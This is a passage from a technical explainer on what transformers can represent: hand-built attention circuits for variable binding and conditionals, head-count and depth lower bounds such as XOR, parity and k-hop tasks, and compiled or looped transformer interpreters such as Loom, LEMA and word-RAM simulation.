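If each line of the program is one position, the head on line 4 can look up `a` by giving each line a score of 3 times its line number, plus 20 if the line assigns to `a`. Lines 1 to 4 then score 23, 6, 29 and 12, and line 3 gets 99.7% of the weight. Without the line-number term, lines 1 and 3 would tie, and the head would return an equal mix of their values, 7 and 2.

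The bonus must never outweigh a real match. With these numbers, an unrelated line 8 would score 24 and outrank the match on line 1. Neighbouring lines must differ by a fixed margin, so the total bonus grows in proportion to the length of the program, and the match score has to grow with it. In an ordinary lookup, where only one key matches, the match score only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

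### The A-to-E rule with hand-set weights

The following weights are an original construction assembled from the parts above. The rule sets E to A + 1 if C is greater than D and to B + 1 otherwise, with both sums taken modulo 10. There are five positions, one per variable, and each can attend to all the others. Each position's vector starts with a one-hot name (5 numbers), a one-hot digit (10 numbers) and some empty workspace. In the example, A = 3, B = 5, C = 7, D = 2 and E = 0, so E should become 4.

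One solution brings A, B, C and D to E and computes there. Layer 1 has four heads, one for each variable. A head's query is nonzero only at E, and its key is nonzero only at the variable it fetches. The correct position scores 10 higher than the others, so less than 0.02% of the attention weight goes to wrong positions. The first two heads copy the digit blocks of A and B into separate parts of E's workspace. The other two turn C and D into plain numbers and write C and −D into the same entry, so that entry holds $u=C-D=5$. The first MLP computes $p=\text{ReLU}(5)-\text{ReLU}(4)=1$.

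In layer 2, the attention heads write nothing. The MLP applies the "if" gadget to the blocks of A and B, shifts the result by one place to add 1 (with 9 wrapping to 0), and subtracts E's old digit. All these units carry a penalty that keeps them at zero unless the name in the vector is E, so A, B, C and D keep their values. The gadget selects the 3, and E becomes 4. If C and D swap values, $u$ is −5, $p$ is 0, and E becomes 6. If C equals D, $p$ is also 0, as the rule requires.

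The comparison and the choice also fit into one MLP. Let $x_a$ be the entry of A's block that is 1 if A equals the digit $a$. The expression

$$\text{ReLU}\big(u-10(1-x_a)\big)-\text{ReLU}\big(u-1-10(1-x_a)\big)$$

is 1 if A equals $a$ and C is greater than D, and 0 in every other case. When $x_a$ is 0, the penalty of 10 outweighs $u$, which is at most 9. For B, replace $u$ with $1-u$, which is at least 1 exactly when C is not greater than D. Ten digits for each of two variables take 40 units, and removing E's old digit takes 10 more. One transformer layer is then enough for the whole rule.

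Transformers can learn this gather-then-compute pattern through training. In *Assign and Add*, a small trained transformer solves prompts such as "b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". Its last attention layer fetches the two numbers to the final position, and the last MLP adds them. When isolated, this path gave the right sum for 99.94% of all pairs. The model uses a single head to fetch a blend of both numbers, much like the averaged digits in the double-addition test. In the A-to-E rule, swapping A and B changes the answer, so a blend would lose information the MLP needs.

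In the other solution, the condition controls the next layer's query, which is closer to what a router does. Layer 1 needs only the two heads that produce $u$. Its MLP computes $p$ and erases E's old digit. In layer 2, a single head at E uses a query that weights the name A in proportion to $p$ and the name B in proportion to $1-p$. In the example, $p=1$, so A's key scores 10 and all the others score 0. The value matrix shifts the digit by one place as it copies, so the head writes a 4 into E's empty digit block.

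Attention weights always sum to 1, so the same head must also copy something into the other four variables, A, B, C and D, and any nonzero value would corrupt them. They therefore read from E, whose digit block is empty at that moment. They receive zeros and stay the same, apart from a leak of less than 0.02%.

| Construction | Layers | Heads | Numbers per position | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
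| Gather, compare, then choose | 2 | 4, then 0 | 37 | 2, then 30 |
| Gather, then compare and choose together | 1 | 4 | 36 | 50 |
| Condition steers the next query | 2 | 2, then 1 | 17 | 12, then 0 |

In Dietz and Klakow's task, a task indicator stored in its own block also specifies which of the five versions of the rule applies, so whether a position should change depends on that block. The direct remedy is to add a layer at the start. One head copies the indicator to every position, and 25 ReLU units, one for each pairing of a version and a variable, record the position's role. Later heads then match roles instead of names. This adds one layer, one head and 10 numbers per position to any row of the table.

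The extra layer is convenient but not necessary. Six heads could fetch all five digits and the indicator in one layer. The MLP could then hold a separate set of 50 units for each version, 250 in all, with the indicator switching off four of the five sets. This one-layer model would need 70 numbers per position.

If the transformers in the experiment had only ten numbers per token, as their block size suggests, none of these versions would fit as written. But a one-hot code uses ten numbers to represent ten digits, while placing the digits on a circle takes only two, so the sizes in the table are sufficient but not minimal.

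### What is left of the pairwise argument

Dietz and Klakow are right that the rule requires considering all the variables together, and E's MLP does this in the gathering construction. The pairwise restriction applies to which positions a head reads from, not to what the MLP computes after several heads have copied their blocks.

No head in the first layer can use C and D to switch between A and B, because changing C from 7 to 1 reverses the condition but doesn't change the ratio of E's attention weights on A and B. Elhage and colleagues saw a related limit in trained one-layer models without MLPs. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it attends and what it outputs are determined separately.

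A second layer removes the obstacle with few weights. With the indicator layer, the steered-query version needs about 5,300 weights, counting every matrix entry, including zeros, while the smallest networks in the experiment had roughly 20,000. So the claim that existing attention mechanisms can't efficiently emulate the router is wrong for this rule, at least as a claim about what a transformer can represent. The transformers that failed on odd iteration counts may have had room for a solution like this one without finding it.

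A transformer also needs another head or layer for each additional variable that the rule must receive unblended, while the router's scoring network receives all the blocks from the start. The difference is trivial for a condition on two variables, but for a condition on fifty, a transformer would need dozens of heads, many layers, or an encoding that lets one head carry several variables without mixing them.

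## What can a shallow transformer provably not do?

The smallest case of conditional routing has two blocks and one condition. In the Endpoint Selection Problem, the input consists of the four tokens u, v, i and #. The model must output u if i is 1 and v if i is 2, at the position of #, a marker that is the same in every input. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) describes a proof about this problem by Tesfaye, Kujawa, Rajaraman and Sundaram. Their model has one attention layer, no MLP and a linear readout, which scores each possible output by a weighted sum of the final vector's entries and picks the highest. They proved that a single head fails however long its vectors are, while two heads succeed with short vectors.

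The failure comes from the pairwise scoring that Dietz and Klakow blamed for their transformer's results. The query at # never changes, so the ratio of attention on u to attention on v can't depend on i.

### One head cannot compute XOR

Suppose u and v are always the letters X and Y, in either order. With the order XY, the answer is X for i = 1 and Y for i = 2, and with the order YX the two answers swap. So the answer gives the XOR of two bits, the order and the selector, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. A head that solved endpoint selection would therefore also compute XOR.

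Hsu and Xu credit Viswanathan with a short geometric proof that no head can. Suppose a head gives the token 0 a weight of 1 and the value (1, 0), and gives the token 1 a weight of 3 and the value (0, 1). Leaving out the weight on the query token, which doesn't affect the argument, the outputs are:

| Input | Head's output | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | (1/4, 3/4) | 1 |
| 11 | (0, 1) | 0 |

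The output for 01 and 10 lies on the line between the outputs for 00 and 11, so a linear readout gives it one quarter of the score for 00 plus three quarters of the score for 11. If both of those scores are below the threshold, so is the mixture. Other weights and values can move this output along the line but never off it. Position vectors can make the outputs for 01 and 10 differ, but the line between them then crosses the line between the outputs for 00 and 11, and the score at the crossing point would have to be both above and below the threshold. This holds for vectors of any length and precision.

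Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) show in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* that one head in this setting can compute exactly the linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold. These include AND, OR and majority, but not XOR. Two heads can compute XOR if one computes OR, the other computes AND, and the readout subtracts AND from OR. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

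The question came from a small transformer trained on modular addition. Parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, was hard to read linearly from any single head's output but almost perfectly easy to read from all the heads together. Someone who examined the heads one at a time could have concluded that the model didn't compute parity.

### Why k heads stop at k bits

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) extends the result to any number of heads. In a one-layer model without an MLP, k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits.

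For k = 1, the claim is again that one head can't compute XOR, but this proof generalises. The difference between the model's scores for the answers 1 and 0 is a fraction $s/d$. The denominator $d$ is the sum in the softmax, which is always positive, so the sign of $s$ decides the answer. Each term of $s$ comes from one position and depends on at most one bit, so

$$s(x_1,x_2)=c+f(x_1)+g(x_2).$$

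To compute XOR, the head needs $s(0,1)$ and $s(1,0)$ to be positive, and $s(0,0)$ and $s(1,1)$ to be zero or negative. Adding the first two and subtracting the other two must then give a positive number. But written out, this alternating sum is

$$[c+f(0)+g(1)]+[c+f(1)+g(0)]-[c+f(0)+g(0)]-[c+f(1)+g(1)]=0.$$

With two heads, the difference is $s_1/d_1+s_2/d_2$. Multiplying by the positive number $d_1d_2$ keeps the sign and gives $s_1d_2+s_2d_1$. Each term is a product of two factors that each depend on at most one bit, so with three bits, each term is independent of at least one. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the term, so the term's contributions to the alternating sum cancel in pairs, and the sum is again zero. The same argument works for k heads and k + 1 bits. With two heads and only two bits, a product like $f(x_1)\,g(x_2)$ depends on both bits and doesn't have to cancel.

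The matching construction uses the number of 1s, $c$. Rajaraman and colleagues choose the weights of head j so that its denominator is $c+j$. For two bits, their recipe gives the difference

$$1+\frac{3.75}{c+1}-\frac{8.75}{c+2},$$

which is 0.375 for no 1s, about −0.042 for one and 0.0625 for two. The sign alternates with the parity, as it should.

These margins are small and shrink quickly as the input gets longer. With ten bits, the same construction makes some heads contribute more than 700,000 each, and the contributions must cancel to about 0.00000003 when seven of the bits are 1. Ordinary 32-bit numbers aren't precise enough for that. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that some finite precision is always enough, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the size of the task. So the result that k heads can compute k-bit parity shows only that suitable weights exist, and training is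 unlikely to find this particular solution for long inputs.

The variant most relevant to routing is a harder version of endpoint selection, in which the parity of k selector bits decides between u and v. It takes exactly k + 1 heads, so the original problem, which has one selector bit, takes two.

Among functions that depend only on the number of 1s in the input, parity needs the most heads. Viswanathan and colleagues show that the number of heads such a function needs equals the number of times its output changes as the count of 1s rises from 0 to n, the input length. For ten bits, majority needs one head, "exactly three 1s" needs two, and parity needs ten.

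Arbitrary functions can need far more heads. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads are enough for any function of n bits, with one head for each subset of the bits, checking whether they are all 1. XOR, for example, is the weighted sum $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$. They also show that almost all functions need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads, because a model with k heads can compute at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions. For 20 bits, the upper bound is about a million heads and the lower bound, ignoring the constant factor, is about 2,600. This is a counting argument, so it doesn't identify which functions are hard. Conditions that programs test, such as C > D, are much simpler than a randomly chosen function.

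### What the head counts mean for real models

The head counts apply to a one-layer transformer with no MLP whose output is read at a token that is the same in every input. Changing any of these conditions can remove the limit.

The readout position matters most for endpoint selection. Hsu and Xu note that the impossibility result no longer holds if the model answers at the position of i, because the query there can depend on i and select u or v. A language model that continues the text "X Y 2" can do this with one head, because the selector is the last token. If the text is "X Y 2 =", the model must answer at the equals sign, and a one-layer model without an MLP needs two heads.

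One head followed by an MLP can also solve two-bit XOR. In the example above, the second entry of the output is 0, 3/4 or 1, and a few ReLU units can return 1 for 3/4 and 0 for the other two values. Hsu and Xu measure how much a nonlinear readout helps by replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial. For n-bit XOR, the number of heads times the polynomial's degree must be at least n, so a quadratic readout halves the lower bound on the number of heads. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size can't compute parity on inputs of every length, even with an MLP.

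The other way around this limitation is to add a second layer, which allows the steered query from the A-to-E construction, with the selector as the condition. Models with dozens of layers and MLPs therefore have several ways to choose between two tokens, but the theorems still restrict what a researcher should expect to find in a single head.

### What one layer cannot carry

Other proofs allow an MLP of any size after the attention layer but limit how much information attention can move, measured as the product of the number of heads h, the vector length m and the number of bits p in each entry. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer model can do the induction head's task only if this product grows at least in proportion to the input length n. A two-layer model needs only a constant number of heads, vectors of constant length and about log n bits per entry.

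The proof treats the transformer as a conversation between two people. Alice has k bits, and Bob has the position of the one he wants. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then give that bit's value. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, her message must contain at least k bits.

Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second. They write down the sequence

`0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?`

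Alice fills the even positions with her bits. Bob puts a question mark in the odd position just before the bit he wants and 0 in the other odd positions. The sequence ends with another question mark. The induction task is to output the token that followed the previous question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

A head at the last position computes a weighted average over all tokens. Its query depends only on the final question mark, so Alice can compute her tokens' share of that average without seeing Bob's. She sends it as one vector and one total weight per head, which takes about hmp bits up to a constant factor. Bob adds his own share and runs the rest of the model. If hmp were much smaller than k, Alice would have sent k bits of information in a message of fewer than k bits, which is impossible.

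The bound is fairly weak. For 12 heads with 64 numbers each at 16-bit precision, it rules out the task only for inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens or more. The one-layer models that Bietti and colleagues trained failed on far shorter sequences, so the bound can't explain their failure. More likely, training didn't find whatever solution a single layer could still implement.

A small change to the proof covers three-way matching. In Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's Match3 task, each position holds a number, and the model must determine whether that number and two others sum to zero. This tests the pairwise restriction directly, because whether one position matters to another depends on what a third holds. Alice writes the number i at position i if her i-th bit is 1, and 0 otherwise, so her bits 1, 0, 1, 1 become 1, 0, 3, 4. If Bob wants bit 3, he writes 40 − 3 = 37, and the last position holds −40.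 The last number is part of a zero sum only if Alice's list contains a 3. The query is again the same in every input, so Alice can compute her share alone, and the size must grow in proportion to n.

A second layer would help on these inputs, because the last position could first fetch Bob's 37 and then search for a 3. This shortcut doesn't work in the full task, where any number could be the first partner. Attention that scores triples of positions would avoid the problem.

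Using the result of one table lookup to search another table runs into the same obstacle. To find f(g(x)) from tables for two functions f and g, the model must look up g(x) before a head can search f's table. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a single layer can't solve this if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. The result is probabilistic, so such a layer must make errors but doesn't have to be wrong every time. They also give anecdotal examples of large language models failing at small compositions, which their theorem doesn't explain.

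### Following a chain with fewer layers than hops

In the k-hop task of Sanford and colleagues, the model repeats the induction step k times, each time starting from the token that the last step found. This is close to dereferencing. Without the equals signs, the program k = 2, j = k, w = j followed by a query for w becomes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
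| Token | k | 2 | j | k | w | j | w |

The chain runs from position 7 to 6, then to 4, then to 2, where it finds the answer after three hops.

One layer per hop would be the obvious design, but Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers with one head each and vectors of constant length are enough. The saving is possible because all positions work at the same time. Suppose that in layer 1 each position finds the previous occurrence of its own token and stores the next position as a pointer. In later layers, each position reads from the position its pointer indicates:

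| | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | points to 2 | points to 4 | points to 6 |
| After layer 2 | has the token 2, one hop away | points to 2, two hops away | points to 4, two hops away |
| After layer 3 | | | has the token 2, three hops away |

In layer 2, position 7 reads position 6 and copies the pointer stored there, so its own pointer now spans two hops. In layer 3, it reads position 4, which has already fetched the 2. Each layer doubles the pointer's reach, because a two-hop pointer leads to a position that holds another two-hop pointer. With L layers, this scheme answers questions of up to $2^{L-1}-1$ hops, which matches the theorem's formula. That is three hops with three layers, seven with four, and 15 with five.

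Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of 0 to 16 hops. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, the longest chain in the experiment. The number of hops doubled with each added layer, but the four- and five-layer models reached only about half as far as the scheme above. Doubling would produce their limits if a model used two layers for the first hop, as the standard induction head does. The attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the construction.

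Rajaraman and colleagues show that one attention layer without an MLP needs at least k heads for k hops. The known one-layer constructions need exponentially many heads in k. For deeper models, Sanford and colleagues prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log k if the number of heads times the vector length stays well below k.

That proof depends on a conjecture about Massively Parallel Computation, a model in which many machines with little memory exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that distinguishing one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes takes a number of rounds proportional to log N. These machines can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so a transformer that solved the task with too few layers would give a protocol faster than the conjecture allows. The result covers only how the required depth grows, so it doesn't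 determine whether five layers could handle 16 hops.

### A limit for several layers without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*) proved the first limit on transformers with several layers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. It applies to decoders, the type of transformer behind nearly all current language models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For any fixed L, there is a chain of L lookups that a decoder with L + 1 layers can follow with a size that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of input tokens. A decoder with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of n.

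This is consistent with the doubling trick because the chain is built to prevent doubling. The tables come in reverse order, and each lookup after the first also needs a key that appears only at the end of the prompt. Suppose one table lists everyone's boss on each weekday, and the prompt gives the weekdays last. An entry can't find the boss's boss in advance, because it would have to store a separate answer for every weekday. The final position must therefore take the steps one at a time. In an encoder, positions can also attend to later ones, so the table entries can use the keys, doubling works again, and a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. One layer is enough if the model writes out each intermediate result.

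The theorem rules out only models whose size, again the product of heads, vector length and precision, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is $n^{1/256}$, or about 1.06, which excludes no real model. Excluding a two-layer model of size 10,000 would take an input of about $10^{1024}$ tokens. The theorem proves that an extra layer can be worth more than any small increase in width, but it doesn't predict where a given model will fail. Its main use so far is in other proofs. For instance, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* to find a function that very shallow quantum circuits can compute but small constant-depth decoders can't.

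Chen and colleagues list the assumptions behind earlier limits on transformers with several layers. Some researchers showed that transformers of constant depth compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can compute, or what a program can compute with logarithmic memory. To conclude that a transformer fails at a task, they must assume that such circuits or programs fail at it, which nobody has proved for these tasks. The bound on the k-hop task assumes the ring conjecture instead. The one-layer bounds on heads and size need no such assumption.

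Chen and colleagues prove their bound without unproven conjectures by using the fact that a position in a decoder can't attend to later positions. This approach doesn't work for encoders, which lack that restriction, and an equally strong unconditional bound for them would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

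## Can a transformer run whole programs, and at what cost?

The A-to-E rule takes a fixed number of steps, but a program with a loop can take any number. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can run such a program only by using the same layers more than once. It can do this by feeding the final vectors back into the first layer or by using chain of thought. The designer also has to decide whether to put the program in the weights or the input.

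People have now built all these kinds of machines. Unless training is mentioned below, a person or a compiler set the weights, so the results show what transformers can represent, not what they learn.

### Compiling a program into the weights

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer layer can do. One operation selects the positions to read from, and another averages the values found there. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

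Tracr stores a function of several variables as a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values, which can become very large. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the table with a list of rules, each of which includes only the variables it needs. Checking whether an eight-letter string is one of 50,000 known words takes a full table of $26^8$ entries, or about 209 billion, but only 50,000 rules. In the A-to-E rule, once the model has computed whether C is greater than D, a table over that condition, A and B has 200 entries, but 20 rules of the form "if the condition holds and A is 3, write 4" are enough. The compiled MLP has one hidden unit per rule, so these rules are in effect the 20 units of the "if" gadget.

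ALTA also adds loops by giving every layer the same weights. Shaw and colleagues' example computes parity from left to right. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first is initially marked as done. In every layer, each position reads its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done and the position is not, the position replaces its bit with the XOR of the two bits and is marked as done. The input 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two, and the last entry is the parity of the whole input.

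The program processes an N-bit input in N − 1 passes through a single set of weights, whereas a one-layer attention-only model needs N heads. But the program gives every position one-hot codes for its own place and its neighbour's, so its width is a little over twice the length of the longest input it supports. Running a different program also requires different weights.

### A fixed interpreter that reads the program as data

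The alternative is to build a general-purpose computer into the weights once and supply the program as input. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues did this with a 10-layer looped transformer that has a single instruction. The instruction subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to another place in the program if the result is zero or negative. It is enough for any computation, but programs written with it are long.

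*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) implements a set of 22 instructions in 8 transformer layers. Its input is a table of 1,024 columns, each a vector of 155 numbers. In the standard version, 32 columns serve as workspace, 64 as memory cells and 928 as slots for instructions. The workspace holds the program counter, which is the number of the next instruction to run. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction, and the output table becomes the next input.

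Most of the pass consists of lookups. Layer 1 uses the program counter as a query and copies the matching instruction into the workspace. Layer 2 fetches the values the instruction refers to, and layer 3 follows a pointer if there is one. Layer 4 does all the arithmetic and can only subtract, so layer 2 negates one of the numbers for an addition and supplies a zero to subtract for a copy. Layer 5 writes the result to its memory column.

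Branching works without attention. Layer 6 checks whether the jump condition holds and computes the program counter plus 1, and layer 7 chooses between that number and the jump target. This is the "if" gadget applied to the program counter instead of a variable. Loom represents every bit as −1 or 1, but attention returns slightly inexact copies, so layer 8 resets any stored value within 0.1 of −1 or 1 to exactly that number. Without this step, errors could build up over hundreds of passes.

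Each variable has its own column, so rebinding a variable overwrites its old value, as in ordinary memory. Loom's STORE instruction lets a program write to an address it has just computed by replacing the write address in the workspace with the computed one before layer 5 reads it. Without STORE, the program has to test every possible index in turn, which takes about 400 instructions for one write to an 81-element array. Adding STORE cut a Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

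Loom can also search memory for a value, but this works only if exactly one cell contains it. If two cells match, the attention head averages their addresses, and the average is not a valid address.

Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, including programs that ran for up to 1,000 instructions. But it is slow, taking about 10 milliseconds per pass on a consumer graphics card. A Snake game needs about 84 passes per move, or 0.8 seconds. Values have only 8 bits. Loom also isn't a language model, since every column can read every other column and rewrite itself on each pass.

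### Writing the machine's state as text

A language model can add new tokens but can't rewrite earlier ones. Older proofs show that chain of thought makes transformers universal by simulating a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape one cell at a time to reach a distant memory cell. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can therefore take on the order of t² tokens.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, simulate a word-RAM instead. This is an idealised computer with registers, numbered memory cells that it can reach in a single step, and instructions for arithmetic, comparison and jumps. Each cell holds a word of w bits. Their construction also keeps the registers and program counter in memory cells, with the program counter at address 0.

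The transcript is a log of writes. Each record gives an address and the new value, both in binary. To read a cell, the model finds the latest record with that address, and a cell without a record counts as 0. Here is the Python program from the beginning, without the print statement, with a, b and c in cells 1, 2 and 3:

| Instruction | Cells the model reads | Records it appends |
|---|---|---|
| 0: a = 7 | cell 0 → 0 | cell 1 = 7, cell 0 = 1 |
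| 1: b = a | cell 0 → 1, cell 1 → 7 | cell 2 = 7, cell 0 = 2 |
| 2: a = 2 | cell 0 → 2 | cell 1 = 2, cell 0 = 3 |
| 3: if a < 5, go to 5, otherwise to 4 | cell 0 → 3, cell 1 → 2 | cell 0 = 5 |
| 5: c = b | cell 0 → 5, cell 2 → 7 | cell 3 = 7, cell 0 = 6 |

To execute the assignment `a = 2`, the model looks up cell 0 at the token that ends the previous step and finds a 2. The lookup takes two attention layers, one to find the matching address and one to move from there to the value. An MLP that contains the program then selects instruction 2 and outputs a 2 for cell 1 and a 3 for cell 0. With four-bit words, the model writes these as `mem # 0001 # 0010` and `mem # 0000 # 0011`, followed by an end marker. At each new token, it retrieves the finished results from the step's starting position and picks out the next bit, so a half-written record can't disturb the computation.

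The branch starts the same way. Cell 0 now contains 3, so the MLP selects the jump and produces a query for cell 1. Two records match, with values 7 and 2, and the head reads the later one, 2. Since 2 is less than 5, the MLP selects 5 as the next instruction. The older value, 7, would have led to instruction 4, which halts. The model then appends a single record that sets cell 0 to 5, so a jump is an assignment to the program counter.

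The assignment takes 23 tokens and the branch takes 12. With 32-bit words, they take 135 and 68. The number of tokens per instruction has to grow at least in proportion to w, because writing out a new w-bit word takes w tokens. Li and colleagues achieve this minimum growth rate for everything except multiplication, division and remainders, which take on the order of w² tokens.

The construction also needs vectors with on the order of w² entries, and w grows with the logarithm of the input length and running time, so longer computations eventually need a larger model. Li and colleagues keep the width fixed by letting the model pass vectors to itself along with its tokens, or by adding a recurrent layer. Whether a plain transformer of fixed width can do it efficiently is an open question. The wide version also assumes hard attention, which gives all the weight to the best match, or to the latest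 one if several tie. An ordinary softmax head would need a bonus for later positions, as in the hand-set lookup of `a`.

Here the MLP's weights still contain the program's instructions. Turkcan describes a 2026 interpreter by Tzamos that takes the program as input instead. This 7-layer transformer, which uses vectors of 36 numbers, reads a program in WebAssembly, a low-level language for web browsers, and writes out a growing trace of the execution.

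### Latest exact match attention

Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, changes attention so that a head can return only the latest match. In LEMA, every entry of a query or key is −1 or 1, and a head returns

$$o_i=\begin{cases}v_\ell & \text{with } \ell=\max\{j<i : k_j=q_i\}, \text{ if any earlier key equals } q_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because there are no scores to compare or average, the head doesn't have to keep all its earlier keys and values. It can keep a Python-style dictionary and, for each token, do one lookup followed by one insertion. If the key for `a` already has the value 7, inserting 2 replaces it, so the attention rule itself handles rebinding. A loop that updates one counter a million times leaves a single entry for that counter, while Li and colleagues' model would have to search a log with a million records for it.

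Brösamle proves that LEMA transformers and word-RAMs can simulate each other. To run a word-RAM program, a transformer with hand-set weights writes a log much like the one above. Its first layers gather the bits of each record, one bit per layer. Two layers then look up the operands, and about w layers do the arithmetic, one bit at a time. For 32-bit words, the transformer needs 70 layers, three heads per layer, vectors of 350 numbers and at most 101 tokens per instruction. A branch takes 34 tokens, because it writes only the new program counter. The number of dictionary entries grows with the number of cells the program uses, not with its running time.

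In the other direction, a word-RAM can run any LEMA transformer with N parameters in a number of steps per token proportional to N, regardless of how much text came before. It stores each head's dictionary as a binary tree and follows the bits of the key from the root to the value. A softmax head would have to score every earlier key. Ordinary hard attention has to find the best match instead of an exact one, and nobody knows a comparably fast method that always finds it. Translating a program into a LEMA transformer and back multiplies its memory use by a factor polynomial in w. It multiplies the running time, excluding the time to read the input and write the output, by such a factor times the length of the program.

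The table compares the hand-built designs, where n is the length of the input.

| Design | Layers | Width | Tokens per instruction | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTA's parity program | 1 shared layer, n − 1 passes | a little over twice the longest input | none | no stated bound |
| Loom | 8, one pass per instruction | 155 | none | 8-bit program values |
| Li and colleagues, wide version | fixed | order of w² | order of w, or w² with multiplication | fixed |
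| Li and colleagues, vector-passing or recurrent | fixed | fixed | order of w, or w² with multiplication | order of log n |
| LEMA | 2w + 6 | 9w + 62 | at most 3w + 5 | order of log w |

A transformer can partly trade layers for tokens. LEMA's construction multiplies two numbers inside its arithmetic layers, so a multiplication takes no more tokens than an addition, while Li and colleagues' construction keeps the number of layers fixed and writes out the intermediate steps as tokens. Either way, using chain of thought as memory takes many tokens. The LEMA model would need up to 101 million tokens to run a million 32-bit instructions, which an ordinary processor core runs in about a millisecond.

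### Training LEMA

Brösamle also trained LEMA models, but on recall and ordinary text, not on running programs. Exact matching gives training no signal, because a small change to a model weight usually doesn't change which keys match. When Brösamle used the exact rule from the start, no query in a 77-million-parameter model ever found a matching key. Brösamle therefore began training with a soft version and gradually sharpened it into the exact rule. The soft version works backward from the most recent position and gives each key a share of the remaining attention weight according to how well it matches.

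In one test, small two-layer models read a list of token pairs and then had to give the partner of each first token. LEMA models trained only on lists of 8 pairs scored over 99.5% on lists of 4,096. Softmax transformers also handled 4,096 pairs, but only after training on gradually longer lists.

Brösamle then gave each first token four different partners in turn, which no model had seen in training. LEMA put 99.6% of its probability on the latest partner, softmax transformers 52.8%, and gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model with a fixed-size memory, 23.3%. Nothing in the softmax models' training distinguished the latest partner from the others. LEMA's preference for the latest partner came from its architecture, which makes it a clear case of inductive bias.

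Brösamle trained models of up to 834 million parameters on ordinary text. The table gives the results for the largest ones. The retrieval test hides a seven-digit number in a long text that repeats the same few sentences.

| | Softmax | Gated DeltaNet | LEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 2.506 | 2.492 | 2.657 |
| Number found, 16,000 tokens | 100% | 39% | 91% |
| Number found, 64,000 tokens | not tested | 10% | 89% |

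The 834-million-parameter LEMA model predicts text about as well as a 456-million-parameter softmax transformer. Its steady score on long inputs is also less impressive than it looks, because repeated sentences produce the same keys and the dictionaries stop changing after a few repetitions. On harder retrieval tasks, LEMA and gated DeltaNet rarely answered correctly.

LEMA is probably worse at text because of the sharpening process and the restriction of queries and keys to −1 and 1, rather than because it prefers recent matches. A 77-million-parameter model that kept the soft version throughout, with ordinary real-valued queries and keys, had a slightly lower loss (3.189) than the softmax transformer (3.256). In the largest LEMA model, 56 of 576 heads never found a match. Training the 77-million-parameter LEMA model on five times as much text improved its loss but made it worse at recalling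 rare phrases.

The benefit is that the time per generated token stays constant until the dictionary is nearly full. The dictionary also fits in ordinary memory rather than graphics card memory. After about 260,000 tokens, each head in the largest model held an average of 18,000 entries, or 7% of what a softmax head would store.

### Processors inside existing language models

Some projects in 2026 built a computer into an existing language model. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Agrawal's Qwenputer, which adds layers to Qwen3.5-4B that work as a 32-bit processor. Its extension, QwenPU, can run a second, tiny language model as an ordinary program. The tiny model writes children's stories, and the large model generates about 25,000 tokens for each character of a story.

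Chawla and Dhiman removed the processor and compiled a story generator into added layers. They trained the generator themselves, restricting its arithmetic to whole numbers that the large model's number format can represent exactly. With Qwen3.5-0.8B as the large model, the generator needs 40 added layers and uses one token per character. The large model's own replies were unchanged on 15 of 16 test prompts.

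The restriction made the generator worse at predicting stories, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 for the model QwenPU runs. The two systems also use different large models, so the token counts don't translate directly into speed. QwenPU's processor can run any network that fits in its memory, whereas Chawla and Dhiman would have to train and compile a new generator for each task.

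## Does training find a general binding mechanism?

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer from random weights to run short programs, to see whether it would learn a general binding mechanism on its own. Each program has 16 assignments, such as `b = 8` or `q = b`, and a 17th line that queries the value of one variable. Variable names are single letters, and values are single digits. The queried variable is one to four hops from its digit, and each distance is equally common. The other lines form distractor chains, some of which branch off the correct one.

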